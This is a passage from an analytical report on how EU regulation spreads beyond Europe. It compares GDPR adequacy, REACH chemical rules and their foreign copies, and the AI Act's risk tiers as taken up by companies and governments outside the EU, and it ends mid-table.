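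Bhatti, who wrote the report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of EU digital regulation, calls the arrangement "regulatory imperialism". Countries that had no say in GDPR have to rewrite their laws to suit it, and the Commission alone decides whether they have done enough. The imbalance of power is real, but Bhatti's own examples make it doubtful that adequacy compelled the copying. In January 2026, Brazil, India, Kenya and South Africa all had GDPR-style laws, but none had an adequacy decision. They may have copied GDPR in the hope of getting one. The EU also actively supported Kenya's bill.

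An EU adequacy decision doesn't necessarily bring European standards to a country's own citizens. Japan already had a data protection law, and the EU's decision depended on Japan adopting Supplementary Rules that give more protection to personal data received from the EU. A Japanese company with customers in Lyon and Osaka may therefore have to give the French customers' data more protection. Many American websites made a similar distinction by keeping a separate version of their privacy policies for Europeans.

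### Brazil's version

Brazil's general data protection law, known by its Portuguese initials LGPD, is one of the best-known copies. Congress passed it in July 2018, weeks after GDPR took effect, and President Michel Temer signed it in August. It came into force in 2020.

Much of the structure of Brazil's LGPD is European. The law distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from an operator (GDPR's "processor"), who processes the data for the controller. It gives people rights of access, correction, deletion and portability. Foreign companies must comply if they offer goods or services to people in Brazil, and Brazil can make its own adequacy decisions about other countries.

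Brazil's legislators changed some important details:

- The LGPD has ten legal bases for using personal data, against six in GDPR, according to LegalForge's *Data Privacy Laws Around the World*. One of the additions is the protection of credit, which is useful to lenders and credit bureaus.
- Fines can reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, with a ceiling of R$50 million. GDPR's percentage is twice as high and applies to worldwide turnover, and its fixed sum of €20 million raises the maximum for small companies instead of capping it for large ones.
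- People can ask for a review of decisions that a machine made alone. An amendment of 2019 removed the requirement that a human carry out the review, whereas GDPR lets people demand human intervention.

A global company with systems built for GDPR would recognise almost everything in Brazil's LGPD but would face much smaller penalties for breaking it. A government that copied the AI Act in this way (Brazil's AI bill is one candidate) might keep the tier names but rewrite the lists of uses under them. Its law would then only partly pass the test of copied laws.

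GDPR was also only one reason the LGPD passed when it did. Rafael Zanatta, director of the think tank Data Privacy Brasil, told Swift that campaigners used the Cambridge Analytica scandal and GDPR's arrival together to argue for an immediate vote. They were in a hurry because Temer supported the bill and would soon leave office. Zanatta also gives some credit to Brazil's loss to Belgium in the football World Cup that July, because a national holiday would have pre-empted the vote if Brazil had gone on to win. Many years of contact between Brazilian legal scholars and their colleagues in Portugal and Spain also contributed.

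### Market pressure, adequacy or older models?

Market pressure accounts for the smallest part of GDPR's spread. Only 7% of the American sites in Frankenreiter's sample met even half of GDPR's requirements for American users. If company practice had made GDPR the global standard, most large websites would have given Americans similar rights by the end of 2018. A few very large companies did extend GDPR's protections beyond the EU, but they were free to withdraw them, as Airbnb did with the right to have data deleted.

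Adequacy explains more, especially for countries that trade heavily with the EU. Greenleaf told Swift that GDPR had been particularly influential in Asia, where South Korea and others passed or updated laws to qualify. CEPA, a think tank that maps GDPR-style laws, says the two main reasons countries adopt them are that they want to keep data flowing with Europe and that many share its concerns about privacy. The map also includes Albania, whose parliament explicitly aligned its law with GDPR in December 2024. Albania's reasons go well beyond data transfers, because it is a candidate for EU membership and must adopt EU law to join.

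Older European models probably drove most of the spread of data protection laws. About 70% of the countries in Greenleaf's 2025 count already had a law by January 2017. Convention 108 has been open to countries outside Europe since 1981, and the Council of Europe has kept it close to EU law. *The European model*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that the Council amended the convention in 2001 to match the directive and modernised it again in 2018. *The European General Data Protection Regulation*, an article on the globalisation of privacy standards, describes another influence, a data protection "club" whose growth put increasing pressure on countries outside it well before the EU adopted GDPR.

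These causes overlap too much to measure each one's share. The directive was both a model to copy and the source of the adequacy reward. Joining Convention 108 also helps a country's application for adequacy, although Greenleaf (2018), in *'Modernised' Data Protection Convention 108 and the GDPR*, was unsure whether meeting the convention's standards would be enough. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Swift that the spread of European data protection law began with the 1995 directive and that GDPR "revived" it.

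GDPR became a standard reference for people who write privacy laws. Even in the US, which had no comprehensive federal privacy law in 2023, at least nine states had by then adopted terms such as "data controller" and "data processor". The case that GDPR also became the standard for how companies treat their users worldwide is much weaker.

### No adequacy for AI

The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. A Canadian company that sells CV-ranking software in the EU has the same duties whether Canada copies Annex III word for word or passes no AI law at all. The Act also doesn't stop European companies from sending AI systems to countries with weaker rules, so the Commission has no restriction it could offer to lift.

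The closest substitute is Article 39, which lets testing bodies in another country carry out conformity assessments if the EU has an agreement with that country. Such an agreement would recognise the testers, not the country's AI law. It would also do little for the seller of a CV ranker, who carries out the assessment without an outside body.

Siegmann and Anderljung identified four ways in which EU rules on AI might enter other countries' laws: governments could see them as a good blueprint, the EU could promote them in international bodies, companies that already follow them could make them easier to copy, and the EU could attach conditions to something that other governments want. Adequacy decisions on personal data are an example of the fourth. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that trade might supply some of the missing incentive for AI laws, because rules incompatible with the EU's would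 burden companies that sell in both places. But a country can avoid incompatible rules by having no AI law. Much of the reason to pass a data protection law is that an adequacy decision is hard to win without one.

The AI Act also had less existing law to build on. By the time GDPR applied, more than 120 countries had data protection laws, often with regulators and trained lawyers who knew the European concepts, so they could adopt GDPR's rules by revising their own. When the Commission proposed its AI risk tiers in 2021, few governments had a general AI law to revise. Most countries also get no reward for copying the AI Act. The clearest exception is candidates for EU membership, which have to adopt it along with the rest of EU law to join. For everyone else, the case for copying the tiers depends mainly on whether they look like a good way to regulate AI.

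## How REACH spread: chemical data rules and hazard lists

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, is in some ways a closer precedent for the AI Act than GDPR is. The EU adopted REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) in December 2006. It has no equivalent of GDPR's adequacy decisions, so a Korean exporter has the same duties in Europe whether or not Korea has a similar law. Like the AI Act, REACH includes an official list of what counts as dangerous. Foreign governments can copy that list into their statutes, and companies abroad into their purchasing contracts, without adopting the rest of the law.

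Before REACH entered into force, the Commission declared its ambition to make the law a global standard, according to Heyen (2012) in *Influence of the EU Chemicals Regulation on the US Policy Reform Debate*.

### From registration to restriction

A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit data on its properties and uses. It cannot sell the substance without registering it, a rule known as "no data, no market". The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year. Tonnage is a rough substitute for exposure, which is hard to know in advance. Companies registering the same substance must share the results of animal tests to avoid repeating them.

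The Commission expected REACH to cost industry €2.3 billion over 11 years, while industry-funded studies estimated up to €10 billion. A later review that Heyen cites put the cost of the first round of registrations alone at €2.1 billion.

The next step is evaluation. ECHA checks whether the registration files are complete, and national authorities investigate substances that look worrying. Either process can lead to a demand for more tests.

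A substance qualifies for the Candidate List of substances of very high concern if the evidence shows that it causes cancer or genetic mutations, harms reproduction, persists and builds up in living things to a dangerous degree, or gives rise to an equivalent level of concern. ECHA added two substances on 4 February 2026, bringing the list to 253 entries, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to list of substances* (2026). One was n-hexane, a common solvent, which qualified on the ground of equivalent concern, according to the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *PRIO has been updated with information about new substances* (2026).

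From there the EU may move a substance to the Authorisation List. Companies then cannot use it unless they apply for permission, as Turkchem's *ECHA Lists Two More Substances as SVHC* (2026) explains. The first six substances reached that list in February 2011. The EU can also restrict a substance, meaning it bans or limits particular uses, even if the substance is not on the Candidate List.

REACH collects data even on ordinary substances, partly to find out which ones belong on its hazard list. The AI Act has no equivalent of REACH's early steps, and companies whose systems are on none of the Act's lists supply almost no information.

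### Bisphenol AF in a rubber seal

The other substance ECHA added in February 2026 was bisphenol AF and its salts. Manufacturers use it to make plastics and rubber, according to Bureau Veritas' *Two New SVHC Under REACH* (2026). Once a substance is on the Candidate List, anyone in the EU who supplies an article containing more than 0.1% of it by weight must tell customers how to use the article safely, and consumers have a right to ask for this information. A producer or importer must also notify ECHA if its articles contain more than one tonne of the substance a year in total, according to Bureau Veritas' *Three New SVHC Under REACH*.

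Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells 50-gram rubber seals to a pump manufacturer in Germany, and 0.2% of each seal, or a tenth of a gram, is bisphenol AF. The manufacturer must tell its customers about the bisphenol AF even if it makes up only 0.0005% of a 20-kilogram pump, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that the 0.1% disclosure threshold applies to each article inside a larger product. If the manufacturer imports 600 tonnes of these seals a year, they contain 1.2 tonnes of bisphenol AF, and it will normally have to notify ECHA as well.

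REACH binds the German importer, not the Malaysian factory. The importer cannot comply without knowing what is in the seals, so it asks the factory for a written declaration. The factory asks the company that mixes its rubber, which asks its own chemical supplier. Three firms in Asia may end up checking their products against a European list, although none has any duty under European law.

The factory could now give the same declaration to a customer in Indonesia, so the added cost of applying EU rules elsewhere, in Siegmann and Anderljung's terms, is close to zero for the paperwork. Changing the rubber would cost more, because a new recipe may need fresh tests under heat and pressure. If some European customers insist on seals without bisphenol AF, the factory may keep two recipes.

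The evidence from outside Europe is mostly about information too. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, reported that a senior Australian official had described seeing more data submitted with new chemicals, data that companies had clearly generated for REACH. According to Pasquier (2022), in *Europe's "REACH" for Leadership in Global Governance*, Dow Chemical said in 2010 that it would base its voluntary worldwide standard for managing chemical risks on its REACH work. Neither case shows a company removing a listed substance from products it sells outside Europe.

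The size of the market effect is hard to measure. Heyen looked for data on how much of American companies' output REACH covered. A German industry representative said the flows of goods were too complex for anyone to compile such figures, and Dow said individual firms' figures were confidential.

### Four laws modelled on REACH, more or less

South Korea, Turkey, China and Britain all have laws that people call versions of REACH, but the laws differ in how much they copied from the EU regulation.

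| Law | Main dates | Substances already on the market | Largest departure from REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's K-REACH | Passed in 2013 | Registration from 1 tonne a year | Data requirements depend on hazard as well as tonnage |
| Turkey's KKDIK | Issued in 2017; registration deadlines from 2026 to 2030 | Registration from 1 tonne a year | Hazard lists start nine years after the law |
| China's Order 12 | In force since 2021; earlier versions in 2003 and 2010 | No general registration | Covers mainly new substances and new uses |
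| UK REACH | In force since 2021; registration deadlines from 2029 to 2031 | Registration from 1 tonne a year | No access to the full EU data |

South Korea adopted the central principle. Almost every substance on its market must be registered, and companies must prove safety. Pasquier cites research by the political scientist Katja Biedenkopf, who found REACH's concepts and language in many parts of the Korean law. She attributed the copying to trade with Europe, Korea's own politics and learning from the EU. Slides on the website of Japan's Ministry of the Environment also link K-REACH to two disasters in Korea, the humidifier disinfectant case of 2011 and an acid leak in the city of Gumi in 2012.

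In January 2025, Korea raised its threshold for registering new substances from 0.1 tonnes a year to one tonne, the same as the EU's, according to CIRS Group's *South Korea Updates K-REACH Regulations Easing Notification Requirements for New Chemical Substances*. A substance with high acute toxicity can need up to 47 test results, and one with low acute toxicity up to 33, according to slides published by NITE, a Japanese government institute. Companies must normally register existing chemicals jointly, and Enviliance's *South Korea Promulgates Latest Revision of K-REACH* describes new rules on how they divide the cost.

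Turkey's text is closer still, following REACH in most details, including forums for sharing data between companies and limits on animal testing. Its deadlines are much later. The National Law Review gives 31 December 2026 for the largest volumes and for substances that cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, and 2028 and 2030 for smaller volumes. CIRS Group's *Turkey Officially Announced to Extend the KKDIK Registration Deadlines* reports that many substances went unregistered under the old deadlines because no company had taken the lead on a joint file. Companies could submit a temporary registration by 30 September 2026, and the authority may grant two more years where access to data is a problem, according to CRAD's *Executive Summary Regarding March Announcements from MoEUCC Regarding KKDIK Registrations*. Turkey's own candidate and authorisation lists also begin only on 31 December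 2026, so for nine years it has had REACH's procedures without the hazard lists.

Consultants sell their services under the name "China REACH", but China's rules are the loosest copy of the four. China first published rules on new chemicals in 2003, before REACH existed, according to CIRS Group's *China New Chemical Substance Notification* (2020). The current rules apply to substances missing from a national inventory of about 45,000 (CIRS Group, 2022) and to new industrial uses of some substances on it. The National Law Review observes that the treatment of new uses resembles an American rule more than a European one. Draft guidance that the Review summarised also departed from REACH by requiring companies to carry out certain tests in China, including those on fish toxicity and biodegradability, so a European test result might not be enough.

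China's 2010 rules were stricter than REACH in one respect, because they required a minimum set of data for every new chemical regardless of volume. Order 12 later reduced China's requirements for new substances. Korea also set a stricter rule than the EU and later relaxed it.

Japan and Canada borrowed less from REACH. They choose existing chemicals for closer study instead of requiring a registration for each one. Pasquier describes both approaches as responses to REACH, but Canada decided to examine the roughly 23,000 chemicals on its market in 1999, seven years before the EU adopted the law.

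### Britain copied the text and lost the data

Britain is the best test of whether a copied law works without the institutions behind the original. After leaving the EU, it copied almost all of REACH into domestic law, with technical changes. The British version took effect in January 2021, though Northern Ireland still follows the EU version. British officials and companies had already worked under REACH for more than a decade.

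But the EU did not give Britain access to the full registration files. According to *REACHing for divergence* (Jones and Burns, 2024), companies that had already registered a substance in the EU had to register it again in Britain, often after buying the right to use data that others owned. The government estimated in 2022 that this would cost between £1.5 billion and £3.5 billion. A system like Switzerland's, which doesn't require full data for substances registered in the EU, could have avoided much of this cost, but Britain would have had to stay aligned with EU rules.

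Instead it postponed the deadlines, first from 2023, 2025 and 2027 to 2026, 2028 and 2030. A regulation that came into force on 6 August 2026 then moved them to October 2029, 2030 and 2031, according to CIRS Group's *UK REACH Transitional Registration Deadline Extension Regulation Officially Published*. The environment department, Defra, has acknowledged that the substances remain on the market while the regulator waits for the data. Britain has copied the "no data, no market" rule but suspended it for most substances already in use.

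The regulator is also small, with a staff of 40 and an expected budget of £13 million a year, compared with 400 staff and €100 million at ECHA, according to Jones and Burns. They conclude that, as a result, it has considered far fewer hazardous substances and restrictions than the EU. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because ECHA serves a much larger market, but assessing a solvent takes about the same expertise whether the market has 67 million people or 450 million.

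Copying the text therefore brought little capacity to enforce it, and Turkey's delays suggest the same. Korea has done better. Companies there had given advance notice of nearly 17,000 existing substances by mid-2019, though a notice is little guide to the quality of the data that come later. Pasquier thought it was too early to say how strictly the Chinese authorities would apply the 2021 rules.

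### The American resistance

The US government opposed REACH before the EU had adopted it. State Department officials raised it with European governments, and American diplomats warned about its effects on trade. *European Chemical Policy and the United States* (Ackerman, Stanton and Massey, 2006) recounts how the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main association, lobbied EU officials directly. Pasquier, who had worked as a lawyer for a chemical company, argues that this campaign could have succeeded, and that the EU prevailed because it patiently answered its critics at the World Trade Organization and involved foreign companies in planning how the law would work. This is a useful correction to theories that rely on market size alone, although nobody can know what would have happened if the EU had handled the opposition less well.

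American law at the time left the burden of proof mostly with the government. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company introducing a new chemical had to submit only the data it already had, and health and safety data existed for only about 15% of new chemicals.

Heyen tested whether REACH would change this through what the political scientist David Vogel calls the California effect. Exporters that already meet a strict foreign standard lobby for the same standard at home, so that their domestic competitors have to meet it too. By 2012 American chemical companies wanted reform, but not a registration system like Europe's. By Heyen's figures, the US produced chemicals worth €584 billion in 2010 and sold perhaps €35 billion of them to the EU. REACH covered about half of those exports, or roughly 3% of US production, so companies probably had little reason to ask for European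 rules on the rest.

American states were more receptive. *From Brussels with Love* (2009), an article by the legal scholar Joanne Scott which Heyen draws on, traces REACH's influence on them. California and Maine both passed laws in 2008 that required officials to identify chemicals of concern in consumer products. California's 2013 regulations take some of their candidate chemicals directly from EU lists, including parts of the Candidate List. The state uses European hazard findings without requiring companies to register every substance as REACH does.

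Congress reformed the federal law in 2016. The House approved the final text by 403 votes to 12, and President Obama signed it on 22 June. The reform gave the government stronger powers to examine existing chemicals, but the US "did not attempt to mimic" REACH, according to Hunton's *Reformed TSCA and REACH*. Pasquier still regards the reform as broadly consistent with the Brussels Effect, because an industry that had complied with REACH came to support stricter rules at home. Pasquier's own account weakens this reading, because industry held out against stricter Democratic bills in 2009 and 2010, and one of its main aims was a federal law that would override the growing number of state bans. REACH may have influenced Congress partly by encouraging the states, whose laws then gave companies a reason to want a single national rule.

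### Testing a substance and classifying a use

California can borrow from the EU's lists because a chemical hazard is a property of the substance. For example, n-hexane has the same registry number in California as in France, and it damages nerves in both places. A government that adopts the EU's listing can also use the tests behind it, though China insists on repeating some of them.

Annex III of the AI Act is not based on test results of this kind. A laboratory cannot tell whether a text classifier is high-risk by examining it, because the tier depends on how the classifier is used. A country that copies Annex III adopts European legislators' judgement about which uses matter. Its officials then have to decide, product by product, whether software that "assists" a recruiter is covered, and they may well decide differently from European officials.

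AI systems also change after someone has assessed them. A chemist who alters a molecule gets a different substance with its own number and data, but a vendor can retrain its CV ranker or replace the underlying language model and keep the same product name. People can then disagree about whether last year's assessment still holds, and the AI Act's test of a "significant" change in design does little to settle the question.

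The contrast between chemicals and AI isn't absolute. The risk from a chemical depends on exposure as well as hazard, which is why American industry preferred a "risk-based" law and why the EU grants authorisations for particular uses. Some dangerous properties of AI, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, belong to the model and can be tested before anyone decides what to use it for. The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models are closer to REACH in this respect. Their threshold of 10^25 operations works rather like tonnage under REACH, as a simple measure for deciding who must produce safety evidence. But further training can change what a model can do, so the evidence goes out of date in a way that data on n-hexane do not.

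The supply chain would also work differently for AI. The Malaysian factory can state the percentage of bisphenol AF in a seal without knowing where the seal will end up. A company that supplies a language model to software vendors can describe how it trained and tested the model, but it cannot say which risk tier the finished product will fall into.

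## What companies outside the EU do with the AI Act's categories

A company outside the EU can sort its AI by the AI Act's risk tiers whether or not its own government has copied them. The largest body of evidence on how these companies use the Act is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), a study of what 2,972 mostly large companies disclose about their AI. In the Foundation's data, 47% of the companies that cited the Act had their headquarters outside the EU, as Hajdari reported in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*.

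### From 2,972 companies to about 96

The 47% is a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those named the AI Act.

| Group | Share of the group above | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | – | 2,972 |
| Say they follow a formal AI governance framework | 13% | about 386 |
| Name the EU AI Act | 53% | about 205 |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% | about 96 |

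Those 96 companies are about 3% of the sample. The published percentages are rounded, so the true number could be from 91 to 102.

The main report supports this arithmetic, though it gives the last share only as "nearly half". The exact 47% comes from a separate analysis by the Foundation, which Hajdari describes as covering 2,973 companies, one more than the report. One page of the report gives the share of companies with a framework as 28.7%, which would more than double the final count. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the accompanying text gives the share without a named framework as nearly nine in ten, and communication services (34.4%) is the only sector with a published figure above 28.7%.

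The Foundation gave more places in its sample to sectors where it thought AI posed greater risks to workers and human rights, then ranked the companies in each sector by market value and number of employees. It aimed for about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones, and let investors nominate companies. A language model then extracted answers from each company's annual reports, policies and web pages, but only where a document stated them explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

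A company that classifies all its software by the EU tiers but never says so publicly would therefore be missing from the 96. But large companies are more likely than small ones to have staff who write about AI governance, so the share among all companies worldwide is probably well below 3%.

Hajdari finds that North American companies make up just under 40% of the non-EU companies that cite the Act, or about 38 of the 600 North American companies in the sample. Asian companies make up roughly 28%, or about 27 of 1,279. British, Swiss, Norwegian and other European companies from outside the EU make up another 24%. About 6% of the North American companies therefore cite the Act, compared with 2% of the Asian ones. Hajdari calls the 28% a "citation rate", but it can't be the share of Asian companies that cite the Act, because that would be 358 companies, more than cite it worldwide.

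Information technology companies make up nearly 40% of the non-EU group, and communication and financial services together make up another 29%. About 34 companies, or 35% of the group, are American, and just over half of those are in IT. One in five American IT companies in the sample cites the Act, a high rate for a country with no general federal AI law and probably higher than the average for many sectors in Europe. About 109 EU companies cite the Act. The sample has 676 companies from continental Europe, some of them outside the EU, so the rate among EU companies is at least 16%, but probably not much higher.

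### Why an American company might cite the Act

Hajdari's article begins by claiming that nearly half of the companies citing the Act "have no legal obligation to follow it". This confuses where a company is headquartered with where it does business. The article later mentions the Act's extraterritorial scope.

Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, shows why some American companies have good reason to pay attention to the Act. Nagrath writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that wants Europe to simplify the law. The maximum fine for the most serious breaches is 7% of worldwide turnover. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine would be $19.7 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it then expected from its entire AI business. A company facing a fine that large might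 cite the Act in its governance documents even if it would never have chosen the EU's categories voluntarily.

The published figures don't separate the companies that sell AI in the EU from those that don't, so all 96 might be legally bound for some of their products, or only a minority. The Foundation's analysis describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and finds it concentrated where companies have the strongest market reasons to align with the Act. That pattern fits both voluntary adoption and what Greenleaf calls extraterritorial application, since the companies with the most European business are also the most likely to be bound. The same applies to the large American developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which they did, according to the Foundation, to keep their access to the European market.

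The figures show that the Act is well known. Among companies that named any framework, 53% cited the Act, compared with 12% that cited the risk management framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology and 10% that cited international AI standards. The Foundation counted answers from 43.6% as "other", many of them internal or non-standard approaches. Most companies named only one framework.

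### Citing the Act and checking decisions

To classify its AI by the EU tiers, a company has to list its systems and decide what each one is for and whether Annex III covers that use. The nearest thing to such a list in the Foundation's data is a formal registry of AI models, which only 2.7% of companies, or about 80, report having. Even if all 80 were among the 205 companies that cite the Act, about 125 would be citing it without reporting a registry. Some of them may keep one internally, but a citation is poor evidence that a company has sorted its products into tiers.

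Similarly, 43.7% of the companies publish an AI strategy, but only 12.4% report a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems. Hajdari describes this policy as requiring a human to review individual decisions, and adds that nearly half of the companies with one have not worked out how it operates in practice. The Foundation's own wording is looser. For a tool that ranks CVs, "oversight" might mean that a recruiter reads each rejected applicant's file, or only that a manager checks the error rate every quarter. Fewer than 12.4% of the companies may therefore check individual decisions.

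Companies that assess risks do not necessarily say who will act on them. The Foundation found 836 companies that reported some kind of AI impact assessment, usually about data protection or privacy, but only 28.7% of these also reported a human-oversight policy. Fowler (2026), who directs the Foundation's work on responsible business, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 7% of companies report a human rights assessment and only 2% report a complaints mechanism. These figures count only what companies disclose, so they overstate how many do nothing.

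Companies that cite the Act tend to do better on strategy, board oversight and openness about data. Among them, companies from outside the EU do better in these areas than EU companies, but 49.4% of the EU companies offer retraining or AI literacy programmes, against 40.6% of the others. Little of the non-EU companies' lead can be credited to the Act, because a company outside the EU that cites a European law is likely to be a large multinational with a compliance department. The Foundation found that companies worth $50 billion or more were nearly twice as likely to have an AI strategy as those worth under $2 billion.

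Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. Hajdari expected the high-risk duties to require these checks from August 2026, but the Omnibus has since postponed those duties to December 2027.

### Little evidence from products that never reach Europe

There is almost no public evidence that companies apply the tiers to products they sell only outside the EU. The Foundation's figures cover whole companies, so they cannot show how a company treats a particular product in a particular market.

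The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article that draws on the Foundation's data, argues that separate systems of AI governance for different markets may prove too complex, risky and inefficient for global companies. The article also gives evidence against this forecast, since some American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services or making special versions for Europe. *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) is more doubtful, and finds the EU's influence less apparent for AI than it was for online shops and social media.

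Some companies may be using the tiers for non-European products without disclosing it, since internal risk registers are rarely public. But they have little reason yet to do more than use the label. The duties for high-risk systems have not taken effect even in Europe. An American vendor that called its product "high-risk" at home would get no legal benefit, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might cite the label against it.

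### Features that Europeans get late, or not at all

Companies also respond to EU rules by giving Europeans a different product, or none. The best-documented recent case is Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant. Apple unveiled it on 8 June 2026 and announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it when their new operating systems came out. European users would still get it on Macs and Apple's headset, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*.

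Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms, rather than on the AI Act's risk tiers. It complained that Brussels' interpretation of the DMA would require it to give other companies' assistants direct access to users' data without essential protections. Apple had proposed phasing in a solution over 18 months. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nothing in the DMA prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

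Apple delayed its AI features in Europe for the second time (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Users in China also had to wait for Siri AI (Chen, 2026, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*), so European law cannot explain every gap in the launch.

The delay may also have been a bargaining tactic. According to van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought in October that Europeans would have to wait at least another five months or so, and saw the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), published on 2 November when Siri AI was still missing, calls the legal argument a pretext. It says Apple probably had not finished the product, which lacked many languages even in its test version, and could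 have launched it in Europe without certain extras, as Google does with Gemini.

Meta released its personal AI agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada before Europe. By 7 December 2026 it was reaching EU users too (Vegvari, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*). A staggered launch does not by itself show that a law caused the delay. Data protection law, as well as the AI Act, could also explain late launches. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) covers research that links data protection law to the slower arrival of language models in Europe.

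The AI Act may affect a model's paperwork more than its European release date. In October 2026 Meta announced Muse Wonder, which it described as a match for ChatGPT and Claude. The company had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that others need to run it themselves. That decision would determine how Meta has to file in Europe, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*.

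None of these cases shows a company withholding a product because the AI Act put it in the high-risk tier, but they are relevant to the market route because they show how easily companies can treat Europe separately. Apple could switch the same assistant on for a Mac in Lyon and off for an iPhone in the same room, and it could keep selling iPhones in Europe without the new assistant. Withholding AI from the EU is much cheaper for a company whose AI is one feature of a larger product than for one that sells only the AI. This supports Crum's argument that companies can offer different AI applications in different places.

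### How contracts reach suppliers in Africa

Smaller companies may have less choice. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) works through four business situations to examine how the Act could affect banks, fintech firms and other businesses in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. It distinguishes being legally bound by the Act from three other kinds of exposure: a customer may write AI requirements into a contract, a company may in practice need evidence of good governance to win European business, and a regulator or investor may start asking questions.

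| Company in Africa | Does the Act bind it? | What can reach it through business relationships |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that sells credit scores to an EU bank | Probably, as a provider | Requests for test results, logs, notice of changes and help with incidents |
| A bank that buys a European system for use only in Africa | Not on those facts alone | The vendor's documentation, restrictions on use and monitoring requirements |
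| A firm that labels data or tests models for an EU provider | Usually not as a provider | A written agreement to supply information, technical access and assistance |
| A subsidiary that uses a system its parent chose | Depends on its role and where the output is used | Group-wide policies, sometimes without access to the technical file |

If a firm in Lagos develops a credit-scoring system and an EU bank uses it to assess loan applicants, the system is generally high-risk because Annex III lists creditworthiness. The bank would want to know how the firm tested the system, where it performs badly and what happens when the model changes. It might ask for more than the AI Act requires, because EU banks must also follow rules on outsourcing and digital resilience. Okoro and Radeljić therefore advise suppliers to separate what the law requires from what the customer prefers. If the same firm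 sold only a tool for detecting financial fraud, the credit-scoring entry would not cover it, but the bank might well ask the same questions.

Contracts can extend the Act's requirements further down the supply chain. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with certain suppliers of its components and services, setting out the information and help the provider needs to comply. A company in Nairobi that labels training data could therefore have to document where the data came from and accept audits, even though it sells no AI systems. It wouldn't need to know the risk tiers in detail, because its customer decides which tier the finished product belongs to.

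A contract can divide tasks and liability, but it cannot change who counts as a provider under the Act. A supplier may struggle to tell whether the Act applies to it, because the Act has no detailed test of when an output is "used" in the EU. For example, it is unclear whether a risk score produced in Johannesburg counts if it appears only on a dashboard that colleagues in Frankfurt can open. A small supplier that cannot afford to resolve the question may accept the customer's terms.

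The legal analysis under the AI Act is the same in all four countries, but companies start from different positions. South African banks have well-established risk controls that they would need to connect to the EU's classifications. Kenyan lenders already follow rules on digital credit, but following them does not produce the technical documentation the AI Act requires. Okoro and Radeljić think the main difficulty in all four countries is fragmented rules more than missing ones. They want African regulators to show companies how existing controls can help, without copying the AI Act into national law.

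An African bank that buys a European system comes closest to using the categories by default. If the bank uses the system only for customers in Cairo, the Act may not apply to the bank, but the product's documentation may still describe the system as high-risk. The bank could adopt that label for its own records. Okoro and Radeljić warn such banks not to rely on the vendor's classification, because a system bought to answer customers' questions could end up helping to decide who gets a loan.

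Nobody knows how often any of this happens. Okoro and Radeljić worked from public documents, without interviews or access to confidential contracts, and partly inferred what companies would do from experience with GDPR and outsourcing rules. They also treated the high-risk requirements as applying from August 2026, although the Omnibus had already postponed them along with the requirement for Article 25 agreements. Customers that ask for these agreements now are preparing for the law or following their own policies.

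Okoro and Radeljić recommend that companies give every AI system a preliminary category. Their list includes "potentially prohibited", "potentially high-risk" and systems with transparency duties, which resemble the Act's categories. It also covers systems connected to a general-purpose model, systems apparently outside the Act's scope, uncertain cases, and systems that are "lower-risk but contractually significant". This last category has no equivalent in the Act and is for software that European law barely regulates but that an important customer wants to know about.

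## Countries that have enacted risk tiers

Few governments outside the EU have enacted a general AI law with risk tiers like the EU's. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, lists four that had done so by early 2026: South Korea, Vietnam, Peru and the US state of Colorado. Several more, including Brazil and Chile, had bills pending. The US federal government, Britain, China, India, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland preferred rules for particular sectors or uses. Kazakhstan and El Salvador, which are not on Park's list, have also passed AI laws.

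South Korea and Vietnam have published the most detailed rules, so the table compares them with the EU. The Korean column draws on Park and on CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre. The Vietnamese column draws on the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and on the official list of high-risk systems in LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

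| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
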